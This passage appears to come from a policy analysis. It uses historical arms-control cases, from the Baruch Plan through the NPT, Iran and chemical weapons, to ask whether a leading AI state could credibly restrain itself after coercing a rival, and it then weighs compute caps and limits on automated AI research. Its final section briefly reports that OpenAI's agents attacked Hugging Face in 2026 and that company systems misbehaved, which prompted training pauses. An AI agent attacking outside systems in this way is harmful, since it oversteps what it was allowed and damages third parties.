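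American planners had also considered what would happen if the deal broke down. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the State Department study on which Baruch based his plan, proposed spreading the authority's reactors and other plants across several countries so that no state would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. Baruch kept this idea, which would have limited what the stronger state could gain by walking out. But it would have worked only once the plants existed, and until then the United States would still have had the only bombs.

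A fairer order might not have saved the talks. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think that after August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb and unlikely to accept international control in any form. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

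American support was shallow too. Baruch and his team wanted only a deal that required no substantial compromise by the United States, and by mid-1946 Truman's administration was continuing the talks mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, and they warn that this is a single case. It is reasonable evidence that "you first, and we will follow" does not reassure a suspicious rival. Since the United States never offered to go first, the case provides little evidence about whether such an offer would have done better.

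### A test ban that left the arsenal alone

In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Unlike the promises of 1919 and 1946, this limit bound the stronger states at once. Other countries could check compliance to some extent from outside, since atmospheric explosions spread radioactive debris. But the treaty allowed underground tests, and it did not remove any of the world's warheads, which had numbered more than 10,000 by 1959.

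President Kennedy wanted the test-ban treaty partly to stop China from building a bomb. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used newly declassified documents to show how far his officials took the idea. In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of the talks was "to halt or delay" a Chinese bomb. Averell Harriman, who later negotiated the treaty in Moscow, believed the two superpowers could together compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

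At the Pentagon's request, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, studied how to make China sign. Their options ranged from diplomacy and propaganda to sabotage, blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. They also considered inducements such as trade, food aid and membership of international organisations. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic and wrote that there was no guarantee China would comply even if it signed under pressure. But he thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between a wider war and China quickly giving in.

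Kennedy was willing to make a significant concession to Moscow in return for that cooperation. The United States had proposed a NATO missile force that would give West Germany and other allies a role in decisions about nuclear weapons, and the Soviet government strongly disliked the plan. Kennedy raised the possibility of dropping it, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved. If the trade had worked, it would have reassured the Soviet Union, America's partner in coercing China, while leaving China with more to fear.

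In mid-July Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would act against China's programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev would not discuss it. He played down the danger and predicted that the bomb would make China "more restrained", arguing that countries without one shouted the loudest. It would also have been very hard for him to plot with Washington against another communist state, even though Soviet relations with China were bad.

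On 31 July the Chinese government denounced the test ban as a fraud meant to preserve a nuclear monopoly, and called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons. The same day, William Bundy, a senior Pentagon official, secretly asked the Joint Chiefs to plan a conventional attack that would damage and delay China's nuclear programme as much as possible. Beijing could not have known about his request, but it had already protested against Soviet participation in talks on nuclear proliferation because it suspected that they were partly directed at China. American documents show that it was right.

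The test ban can't have caused the Chinese programme, because Mao Zedong had ordered it in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. American nuclear deployments on Taiwan in 1958 reinforced his decision. A State Department study of October 1963, quoted by the National Security Archive, found that a nuclear capability had "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack. The test ban didn't reduce China's need for a deterrent, because it left the United States as able to attack China as before.

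Kennedy did not see the American limit as permanent either. He told Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested. So the United States was offering China restraint only as long as China had no bomb.

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. It used enriched uranium, which startled American analysts. They had expected plutonium, partly because they had mistaken a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. In September 1963 Kennedy and Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, had discussed a commando raid on sites such as Baotou, though Kennedy doubted that the aircraft would get through. A raid there might still have slowed the Chinese, but it would have been based on a mistake about what the plant did. An attacker that makes such a mistake will find it even harder to persuade its target that it only wanted to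 remove a specific danger.

After the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first. This was restraint in conduct, and roughly the assurance that the test ban had failed to give China, whose leaders had lived for years with the possibility of an American nuclear attack. Nobody could verify such a promise, and China continued to build its arsenal.

The test ban somewhat reassured the United States and the Soviet Union about each other, since each had a large arsenal and gave up the same kind of test. Most other governments signed too, but France and China refused. France was an American ally and had no reason to fear an American strike, so China's hostility to the two superpowers can't fully explain its own refusal.

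France and China were both still developing their weapons, and a ban on atmospheric tests restricts a state that has just begun testing much more than one that has already finished hundreds of tests. The training cap in MIRI's draft agreement would also affect states unequally, because they could keep any larger models they already had.

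## What happened when disarmament was tied to nonproliferation after 1968?

The 1963 test ban removed no weapons. In 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which dealt with both the spread of nuclear weapons and their removal. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (in place of the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member must forgo nuclear weapons. In return, according to The Astana Times' *NPT Nuclear Talks Enter Final Stretch in New York* (2026), members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy under international safeguards and commit to pursuing nuclear disarmament.

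### A duty to negotiate

The promise to disarm is in Article VI, in which each member undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. This obliges the five to negotiate, but not to scrap any particular warhead by any particular date. The article provides for no inspections or penalties. The other members' duties are much firmer. They may not acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their nuclear sites.

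Like the promise at Versailles, Article VI set no deadline. But this time the weaker side had some leverage, because the treaty ran for only 25 years unless its members agreed to extend it. Reif (2013) finds it hard to imagine that the non-nuclear states would have agreed to a permanent extension in 1995 if the nuclear states had denied any duty to disarm. The non-nuclear states did agree, and they received new pledges at the 1995 conference and at two later ones.

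| Year | What members agreed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | To complete a full test-ban treaty by 1996, and to work for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | States signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has never entered into force. The Middle East has no such zone. |
| 2000 | Thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals and the preservation of the 1972 treaty on missile defence | The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002. No nuclear-weapon state has eliminated its arsenal. |
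| 2010 | A 64-point action plan on disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses | An American-Russian treaty, New START, took effect in 2011. Nothing has replaced it. |

In 1995, the non-nuclear states gave up their best leverage by agreeing to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently. They could no longer withhold their votes for a further extension, and the nuclear states still had all of their pledges to carry out. A target that permanently gives up its AI programme in exchange for the attacker's promise of later restraint would be in the same position.

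The nuclear states have nevertheless cut their combined arsenals, which held about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. In January 2025 they held 12,241, of which 90% were American or Russian, according to estimates by a Swedish research institute cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow, in which each side gave up weapons in return for cuts by the other, as the naval powers had in the 1920s. The cuts are therefore weak evidence that a strong state will limit itself for the sake of a state with nothing comparable to trade.

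New START, the last of these agreements, has now ended. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed inspections. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, partly because of complaints about how it was working, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia (2026). Both sides seem to have roughly kept to the limits, but without inspections the United States could conclude only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to an American report quoted in Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

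In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Sobhan (2026) reported in *New START* that its expiry left Russia and the United States without limits on their arsenals for the first time in decades. In November Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to Hilotin (2026) in *'No winners in nuclear war'*. They set no timetable and did not commit to a treaty.

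### The 2026 Review Conference

Members of the NPT meet about every five years to review it. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withheld the final draft because he could see members would not agree on it.

One important obstacle to agreement at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the drafters had removed a passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Geo News reported that the drafters had also removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor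 to New START. The failed text therefore still named a limit on a country without nuclear weapons, but no longer included its plainest request to the two countries with the most.

Observers disagree about how much the nuclear states' own record contributed to the failure. Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) blames a single regional dispute, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear-weapon states' reluctance to talk seriously about disarmament.

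Goodman's account fits the final days of all three conferences better. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia did so over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it occupied. Non-nuclear states have complained about Article VI for decades, and in 2017, 122 countries adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. But only North Korea has announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The nuclear states have lost some goodwill by breaking or delaying their promise on disarmament, but so far they have not lost the nonproliferation commitments they received in return.

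### "Nuclear apartheid"

India never accepted that bargain. In May 1998 it tested five nuclear devices. A few months later Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that the permanent extension of the NPT had made the five states' arsenals legitimate forever, and asked why nuclear deterrence would not work for India if it kept Western countries safe. He said India would accept either disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone.

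The argument is hard to rebut as a complaint about fairness, but it explains India's decision less well. India had exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, long before the extension. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, two years before China's first test, and it believed that Pakistan was building a bomb with Chinese help. The party that came to power in March 1998 had also promised during its campaign to reconsider India's nuclear policy. These motives would probably have led India to the same decision even if the five had kept more of their pledges.

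Singh's complaint still influenced how India presented its tests and made foreign condemnation easier to resist at home. A target of coercion over AI could make the same complaint. The attacker should expect this even if the target's real reasons for building frontier AI have nothing to do with unequal treatment.

### Does disarmament by the nuclear states help?

Many governments believe that disarmament by nuclear states encourages others to support nonproliferation. *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf, 2012) examined this "linkage hypothesis" by comparing the arguments for and against it. Some critics think disarmament elsewhere is irrelevant because states decide whether to build a bomb for other reasons. Others fear that if the United States cut its arsenal, allies that relied on it for protection might want weapons of their own.

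Knopf concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend, on balance, to increase support for nonproliferation, but that so many other factors affect governments' decisions that disarmament alone will not solve the problem of proliferation. His conclusion rests mainly on the plausibility of the arguments.

Statistical studies have been less favourable. Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, used data on the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 and looked for effects on three kinds of behaviour:

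- whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons;
- whether states gave sensitive nuclear help to countries without the bomb;
- how states voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council.

He found no evidence of a relationship with any of them, and the result held when he measured American nuclear weapons differently or analyzed only parts of the data. In an earlier collection of studies, Gartzke and Kroenig also found little systematic evidence that nuclear posture affects proliferation.

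These results should reduce confidence in a strong link, but they cannot rule one out, for two reasons. The first is that weapons programmes are rare. Suppose ten states would normally start one in a 30-year period, and American restraint would cut this by a quarter, to 7.5. If programmes start at random and independently, the difference between two such periods would typically vary by about 4 through chance alone, so a real effect of 2.5 could easily go unnoticed.

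The other reason is that the American arsenal never came close to zero. A country that feared 20,000 American warheads had almost as much to fear from 5,000. Kroenig's data can show that trimming an enormous arsenal did not change much, but they contain no example of the United States giving up its advantage. The data are therefore more relevant to an attacker that offers to train slightly smaller models than to one that offers to stop training.

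Reif reports that a bipartisan American commission in 2009 doubted whether unilateral American cuts would have any good effect on countries like North Korea and Iran. But it thought that other nations might withhold support for nonproliferation if the nuclear states took no further agreed steps. On that view, restraint does more to win the help of third parties than to persuade the target. That help would still be valuable to a state that coerces a rival over AI, because it may need other countries to enforce limits on chips.

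Restraint is only one possible explanation for why so few states have the bomb. Scheinman (2021) notes that the number of nuclear-armed states was about the same as thirty years earlier, since South Africa had given up its weapons and North Korea had acquired some. In the 1960s, forecasters had expected 20 to 25. Researchers also propose other causes, including a widely shared norm against proliferation, cooperation between the major powers and American security guarantees.

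### Osirak and a demand that Israel ignored

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. Iraq was a member of the NPT and had agreed to IAEA inspections. Israel had never joined the treaty and almost certainly had nuclear weapons already, though it has not officially admitted having them.

Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which strongly condemned the attack and called on Israel "urgently to place its nuclear facilities" under IAEA safeguards. The Council asked the attacker to accept the same inspections as its target, which is close to reciprocal self-restraint, though inspections alone would not have capped Israel's arsenal. The resolution imposed no penalty, and Israel did not comply.

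The raid destroyed the reactor but made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that it led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme and forced the country onto a slower and more difficult technical route. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Supporters of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and nobody knows how far it would have got with the reactor.

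Israeli restraint probably would not have changed Iraq's response. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, was at war with Iran and wanted to lead the Arab world. But Israel bombed a reactor that Iraq had declared and opened to inspectors, which gave any future target a reason to hide its work.

### Iraq after 1991

A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991. Security Council Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire, required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Trade sanctions would continue in the meantime. Paragraph 14 described Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction and towards a worldwide ban on chemical weapons.

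The ban on chemical weapons followed within two years. The regional zone remained a goal with no deadline and no obligations for Iraq's neighbours, and Israel kept its arsenal.

Inspectors and the Iraqis themselves destroyed nearly everything the resolution covered. But Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and could not prove it later. Reid Pauly discusses the case in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book on coercion. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show that Iraq tried never to reveal more than it thought its enemies already knew. Iraq stopped making concessions once Saddam decided that no amount of compliance would lift the sanctions.

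Saddam had grounds for thinking so, because in 1998 the United States made his removal official policy, and he then had nothing to gain from further cooperation. American and British forces invaded in 2003 and found no stockpiles. In Pauly's account, Iraq mainly lacked an assurance about punishment. The unfulfilled goal of a regional zone gave Iraq a good argument, but there is little sign that a better offer on Israel's weapons would have been decisive.

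Libya's case supports the same conclusion. In 2003 its ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed to abandon his weapons programmes, though he had suspected that the United States and Britain meant to disarm him and attack anyway. According to Pauly, the two governments overcame this suspicion over many months by shutting out officials who wanted to wreck the deal and by showing Libya how much they already knew. Neither limited its own nuclear weapons in return. In 2011 both helped to overthrow Qaddafi, which Pauly counts as a broken assurance. North Korea's state media later said that the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming and then "swallowed it up by force".

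### Iran: an agreement without American disarmament

A coercer's bad reputation does not make every later deal impossible. In 2015, four years after Qaddafi's death, Iran agreed with the five nuclear-weapon states and Germany to limit its nuclear programme. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. These limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. In exchange, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions.

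Pauly credits several assurances for Iran's decision to accept:

- President Obama's government separated the nuclear demands, and the sanctions attached to them, from its complaints about Iran's missiles and foreign policy.
- An American law set bounds on how Congress could intervene in sanctions relief.
- Israel decided at that time not to bomb Iran by itself.
- Iran could tell from IAEA reports that its rivals already knew a lot about its past weapons work, so concessions would expose less that was new.

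All of these concerned how other states would treat a compliant Iran, and none reduced a nuclear arsenal. The case is therefore good evidence that a target may comply without any matching limit on the states that coerce it. It is weaker evidence about whether the target trusts those states, because Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, continued to say publicly that he distrusted the United States.

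The assurances were also easy to withdraw, because Iran had accepted limits on its capability in exchange for a promise about conduct that the United States could reverse in a day. In 2018 President Trump left the agreement and restored the sanctions, although IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran stayed within them for another year, then began to exceed them, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%.

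On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. On 22 June the United States joined the attack, striking three nuclear sites. Its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the mission was not about regime change. Within hours Trump publicly asked why there should not be a regime change, which left Iran with two incompatible accounts of American aims.

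Two of the problems Pauly describes occurred together. Israel could attack whether or not Washington wanted to keep negotiating, and American demands seemed to be growing. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. For months, inspectors could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which Iran could enrich further for use in weapons. A wider war with the United States and Israel followed in 2026.

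At the Review Conference, Iran and several other countries stressed that two nuclear-armed states had attacked the inspected sites of a state without nuclear weapons. This complaint was about both the attack and the inequality in weapons, so we can't tell from it which mattered more to Iran. No one has tested whether an offer to put Israel's own facilities under inspection, as the Security Council requested in 1981, would have made the attackers' aims more believable.

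### Chemical weapons: a limit that the United States kept

The United States eventually made a commitment on chemical weapons that it had declined to make on nuclear weapons. It had wanted to keep 2% of its chemical stock until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined a ban. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped that condition. He promised that, once a treaty was in force, the United States would never use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and would destroy all of them within ten years.

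The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and applies the same rules to all of its members, which now number 193. Under international inspection, the United States destroyed about 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents. It fulfilled its commitment in July 2023, when it destroyed its last munition, eleven years after an extended deadline. Russia finished destroying its larger stock in 2017. Unlike Article VI of the Nonproliferation Treaty, the convention set a deadline, provided for inspections and defined when disarmament would be complete.

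Syria stayed outside the convention. Its officials had long said they would not join while Israel had nuclear weapons. In August 2013, during Syria's civil war, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened air strikes. Russia, Assad's most powerful ally, then proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention within weeks, though Israel had conceded nothing. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all of which had left the country by June 2014.

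But chemical attacks continued. International investigators blamed Syrian government forces for several attacks with chlorine, a common industrial chemical, and for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Syria had evidently kept or rebuilt some of its capability. After Assad fell in December 2024, the inspectors said they might have more than 100 sites to examine.

American restraint probably accounted for only a small part of the partial success in 2013. Assad faced a threat of attack, although it was uncertain because Britain's parliament had voted against taking part and Congress might have done the same. Russia supplied his arms and protected him in the Security Council, so he could hardly refuse its proposal. The chemical stockpile was also worth less to him than it had once been. Syria had built it largely to deter Israel, and its aircraft and artillery killed far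 more people in the civil war. Giving up the stockpile removed the immediate reason for American strikes and made Assad a necessary partner in carrying out the deal.

American restraint did make the deal easier to arrange. Because the United States had nearly finished destroying its own chemical weapons, it could ask Syria to join a treaty that already bound both Washington and Moscow. Russia could then present Syria's surrender as acceptance of a universal rule. The treaty also supplied trained inspectors and accepted procedures, and the US Army neutralised Syria's most dangerous chemicals aboard a ship, using equipment that drew on its experience destroying American weapons. A matching limit on the coercer can therefore help even when the target learns nothing about the coercer's motives.

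The United States had given up little military power to get these advantages. It still had nuclear weapons and the world's best conventional forces, and its commanders had little use for nerve gas. In Kydd's model, even a government bent on dominance might have accepted the sacrifice. Frontier AI is a much harder case because a leading state would be giving up something its armed forces want.

### Comparing the cases

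The table below includes promises about the coercer's conduct because in several cases the coercer made no promise about its own weapons. Counting the rows would be misleading because the United States had a leading role in most of them, and six of the eight are about attacks on, or pressure against, states in the Middle East and North Africa. The cases also aren't independent, since governments learn from one another's experience, as North Korea did from Libya's.

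The selection also leaves out successes such as South Korea and Taiwan, where quiet American pressure stopped weapons programmes in the 1970s without any American disarmament. Both depended on the United States for protection and had less reason to fear its aims. States that face open threats or air strikes usually distrust the coercer already. The selected cases therefore make assurances look harder to give than they might be between friendlier states.

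Chemical weapons are the only case in the table where the stronger state made a binding, verified promise about its own weapons and kept it. In that case, a powerful ally also pressed the target to give way, and the weapons had lost much of their value. With only one such case, nobody can separate the effect of restraint from the effects of the ally's pressure and the weapons' reduced value.

| Case | Promise made | Binding? | Verified? | Kept? | Target's response |
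| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPT, from 1968 | Nuclear states will negotiate towards disarmament | Yes, but with no date | Only through separate American-Russian treaties | Partly; large cuts, but no disarmament | Nearly all members stayed without the bomb; India refused to join |
| Pledges of 1995, 2000 and 2010 | Test ban, elimination of arsenals, further steps | Politically, not legally | No | Mostly not | Protests and a separate ban treaty; almost no withdrawals |
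| Osirak, 1981 | None by Israel; the Security Council asked it to accept inspections | No | No | Israel did not comply | Iraq began a secret weapons programme |
| Iraq, 1991 | A regional zone as a goal; an end to sanctions after disarmament | The zone, no; sanctions relief, yes, on conditions | Only Iraq's side | No zone; most sanctions stayed until 2003 | Iraq largely disarmed, hid its past work, then stopped cooperating |
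| Libya, 2003 | No attack if Libya disarmed | No | Only Libya's side | Until 2011 | Libya gave up its programmes |
| Iran, 2015 | Sanctions relief; no limit on other states' weapons | Politically; the United States could leave | Mainly Iran's side | Until 2018 | Iran kept to the limits until 2019, then exceeded them |
| Iran, 2025 | An American statement that the aim was not regime change | No | No | Trump cast doubt on it within hours | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors |
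| Chemical weapons and Syria, 2013 | The United States will destroy its own stock | Yes, with a deadline | Yes | Yes, eleven years late | Syria gave up its declared stock, but chemical attacks continued |

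## Which limits would match, and has either government accepted any?

Matching limits were easy to define under the Chemical Weapons Convention because every member had to eliminate all its chemical weapons, so the same limit also meant the same percentage cut. Few people want governments to give up AI altogether, and when a limit is above zero, two states can both call for matching restraint while one means an equal limit and the other means an equal percentage cut.

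### Same rule, same cut or same lead

Suppose state A has 10 units of compute, and its attack has cut state B's compute from 3 units to 1. "Matching" limits could mean that both states obey the same rule, give up the same share of what they have, or return to their relative position before the attack.

| | A's compute | B's compute | A's compute as a multiple of B's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |
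| After the attack | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Common cap of 5, on the first day | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Common cap of 5, once B has built up to it | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Both states halve their compute | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| A cuts to the old ratio at once | 3.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| A stays at 10 until B has rebuilt | 10 | 3 | 3.3 |

B would call the common cap of 5 fair. B would give up nothing and could grow to five times its present size. A would object that it alone gives anything up, and that B could end with more compute than it had before the attack. A might instead offer a common cap of 10, which also applies the same rule to both but would require A to give up only its future growth.

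A would find it easier to defend halving, since each side gives up the same share of its compute. B would answer that it is being asked to give up half of what the attack left, and that A would still have ten times as much compute. If the cuts count from the day before the attack, B has already lost two-thirds of its 3 units, so an equal percentage cut would take A from 10 to 3.3, ask nothing more of B, and restore the old ratio.

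Restoring the old ratio fits A's claim of limited aims best, because it removes only the relative advantage that the attack created. B might accept it as a minimum while complaining that it is still behind A and has a third of its former compute. A would complain about giving up 6.7 units after destroying 2. If a third state has 4 units, A would also fall behind that state immediately.

A would give up less if it restored the old ratio by staying at 10 while B rebuilds. This is the compute version of the 12-month halt in the earlier example. B would face a much stronger A in the meantime, so the time needed to rebuild would matter a lot to it. B should also make sure that the offer is to restore the ratio rather than the absolute gap. A led by 7 units before the attack and by 9 after it, so A could restore the old gap by dropping only to 8, which would leave B with an eighth of A's compute.

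Arms control treaties have used more than one of these meanings of matching limits. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 fixed ratios between fleets, whereas New START gave the United States and Russia the same ceiling. The equal ceiling was easier to accept because the two arsenals were already similar. The choice of meaning matters most after a successful attack, because the attack leaves the two sides' capabilities further apart.

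### What to limit

State A could limit things other than compute. Each limit would require it to give up something different and would leave it other ways to advance.

| Limit on | What the leader gives up | What it can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The size of each training run | Its next largest model | Find better training methods, buy chips, make more use of the models it has |
| Total compute | Research capacity, income from customers and room to expand | Use its remaining chips more efficiently |
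| Fully automated AI research | Little until its laboratories are close to it, then perhaps a decisive lead | Train frontier models with human researchers |
| Military use | Speed in some operations | Build stronger models and use them outside the armed forces |
| Deployment | Income, and what it learns from users | Train new models and use them inside the laboratory |

A cap on training runs may restrain a state less than it seems to. Say A uses 6 of its 10 units to train new models and 4 to run existing ones. If it stops training, it can use all 10 to run two and a half times as many copies. If those copies work on AI research, A may find better methods faster during the halt than it did before.

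A limit on deployment has a similar weakness. It would hurt A's companies, but it would also free the chips that had been serving customers. Automated research takes place inside the laboratory, so A would not have to release the model that does it.

Limiting total compute would close most of these gaps, but the state would give up much more. The same data centres serve banks, hospitals and ordinary businesses, and a state that dismantled some of them could not rebuild quickly if the deal failed. American policy favours more compute. In November 2026 President Trump said he would keep pushing for new data centres and would not allow American companies to build them abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

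A state that leads in AI gives up little by accepting limits on military use, because it keeps all its models. The limits do address a real fear. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He thinks commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for people. But these limits would not protect B from a lead that A might use later, since A could drop them whenever it wanted.

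After an attack, A's simplest course is probably to limit in its own programme what it damaged in B's. If it destroyed a training cluster, it could leave an equivalent share of its own training chips idle. If it spoiled one training run, it could postpone a comparable run for the time B lost. B could then compare the two losses directly, which it could not do if A destroyed a data centre and then adopted a rule about drones.

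### Dates, allies and companies

If A halts for a fixed period and B's repairs take longer, A's lead still grows, as in the earlier example. The halt could instead last until B recovers, but then B could prolong the halt by repairing slowly. A sensible compromise would end the halt when B recovers or on a fixed later date, whichever comes first.

The start date also matters. If a government announces a halt that begins in three months, its laboratories can use that time to finish their current work, and its lead grows to nine months before the halt begins. If the limit is a percentage cut, A can also buy chips before the date of the count.

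B will also count the compute A can rent from its allies. If A cuts its own compute to 3.3 units and rents 4 from an ally, it has 7.3. The United States already treats this as a serious problem when China does it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries' data centres. Any matching limit on the United States would have to stop American companies from using third countries' data centres in the same way.

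That would need the allies' consent, and neither country has a bloc it can commit. Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, has 26 signatories but is only a non-binding declaration, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has 37 members. Kazakhstan has joined both, so the two sides would have to agree on whether to count its chips and in whose total.

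In the United States, private companies do the frontier work, so a president's promise to restrain American AI means little to B unless the companies have to obey it. B would want to see a law, a licence condition or an enforceable order. A pause by one company is weaker still. If A's leading company is one month ahead of its closest domestic rival and halts for six months, the rival overtakes it, and A's best model ends up only one month behind where it would otherwise have been.

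### Who is nearest to the red line?

Hendrycks and his co-authors most want states to enforce a limit on fully automated AI research. By 2026, two American companies were publishing measurements of how close they were to fully automating their AI research.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise all of this work. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to rate the work, and a company's model is poorly placed to judge its own contribution impartially.

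In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

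Outside evidence is also a reason for caution. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results. Two cases is a very small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models.

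So neither company has crossed the line that Hendrycks and his co-authors draw. That doesn't settle whether the line is in the right place. If research tasks are done one after another, and AI does a fraction *f* of them instantly while people do the rest at the usual speed, research as a whole goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast.

| Share of research that AI does (*f*) | Greatest possible speedup |
| --- | --- |
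| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Anthropic's 26% measures who leads the work, not how much time it takes, so the first row is only a rough guide to the company's position. The lower rows are more important because a laboratory where people still did a tenth of the research could reach the tenfold speedup that worries Hendrycks and his co-authors without breaking a ban on fully automated research. A stricter rule might forbid AI from leading more than half of the work. The parties would then need to agree on how to measure AI's share, which each company now measures for itself.

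A leader would have a strong reason to prefer the looser rule. If the limit were 20%, Anthropic would already be over it by its own count. OpenAI has a published target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, so a US government that threatened to sabotage that kind of work in China would be threatening work that an American company openly plans to do.

On the public evidence, the United States could not enforce this red line on China without soon having to restrain its own companies or explain why it had not. An American laboratory would not necessarily be the first to cross the line, though. A laboratory with weaker models, desperate to catch up, might hand over its research earlier and might do so without telling anyone.

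### Pauses that companies chose

American companies held back some frontier work in 2026, mostly because their own systems had misbehaved. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that OpenAI was using to prepare its latest models for release. Its largest planned run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

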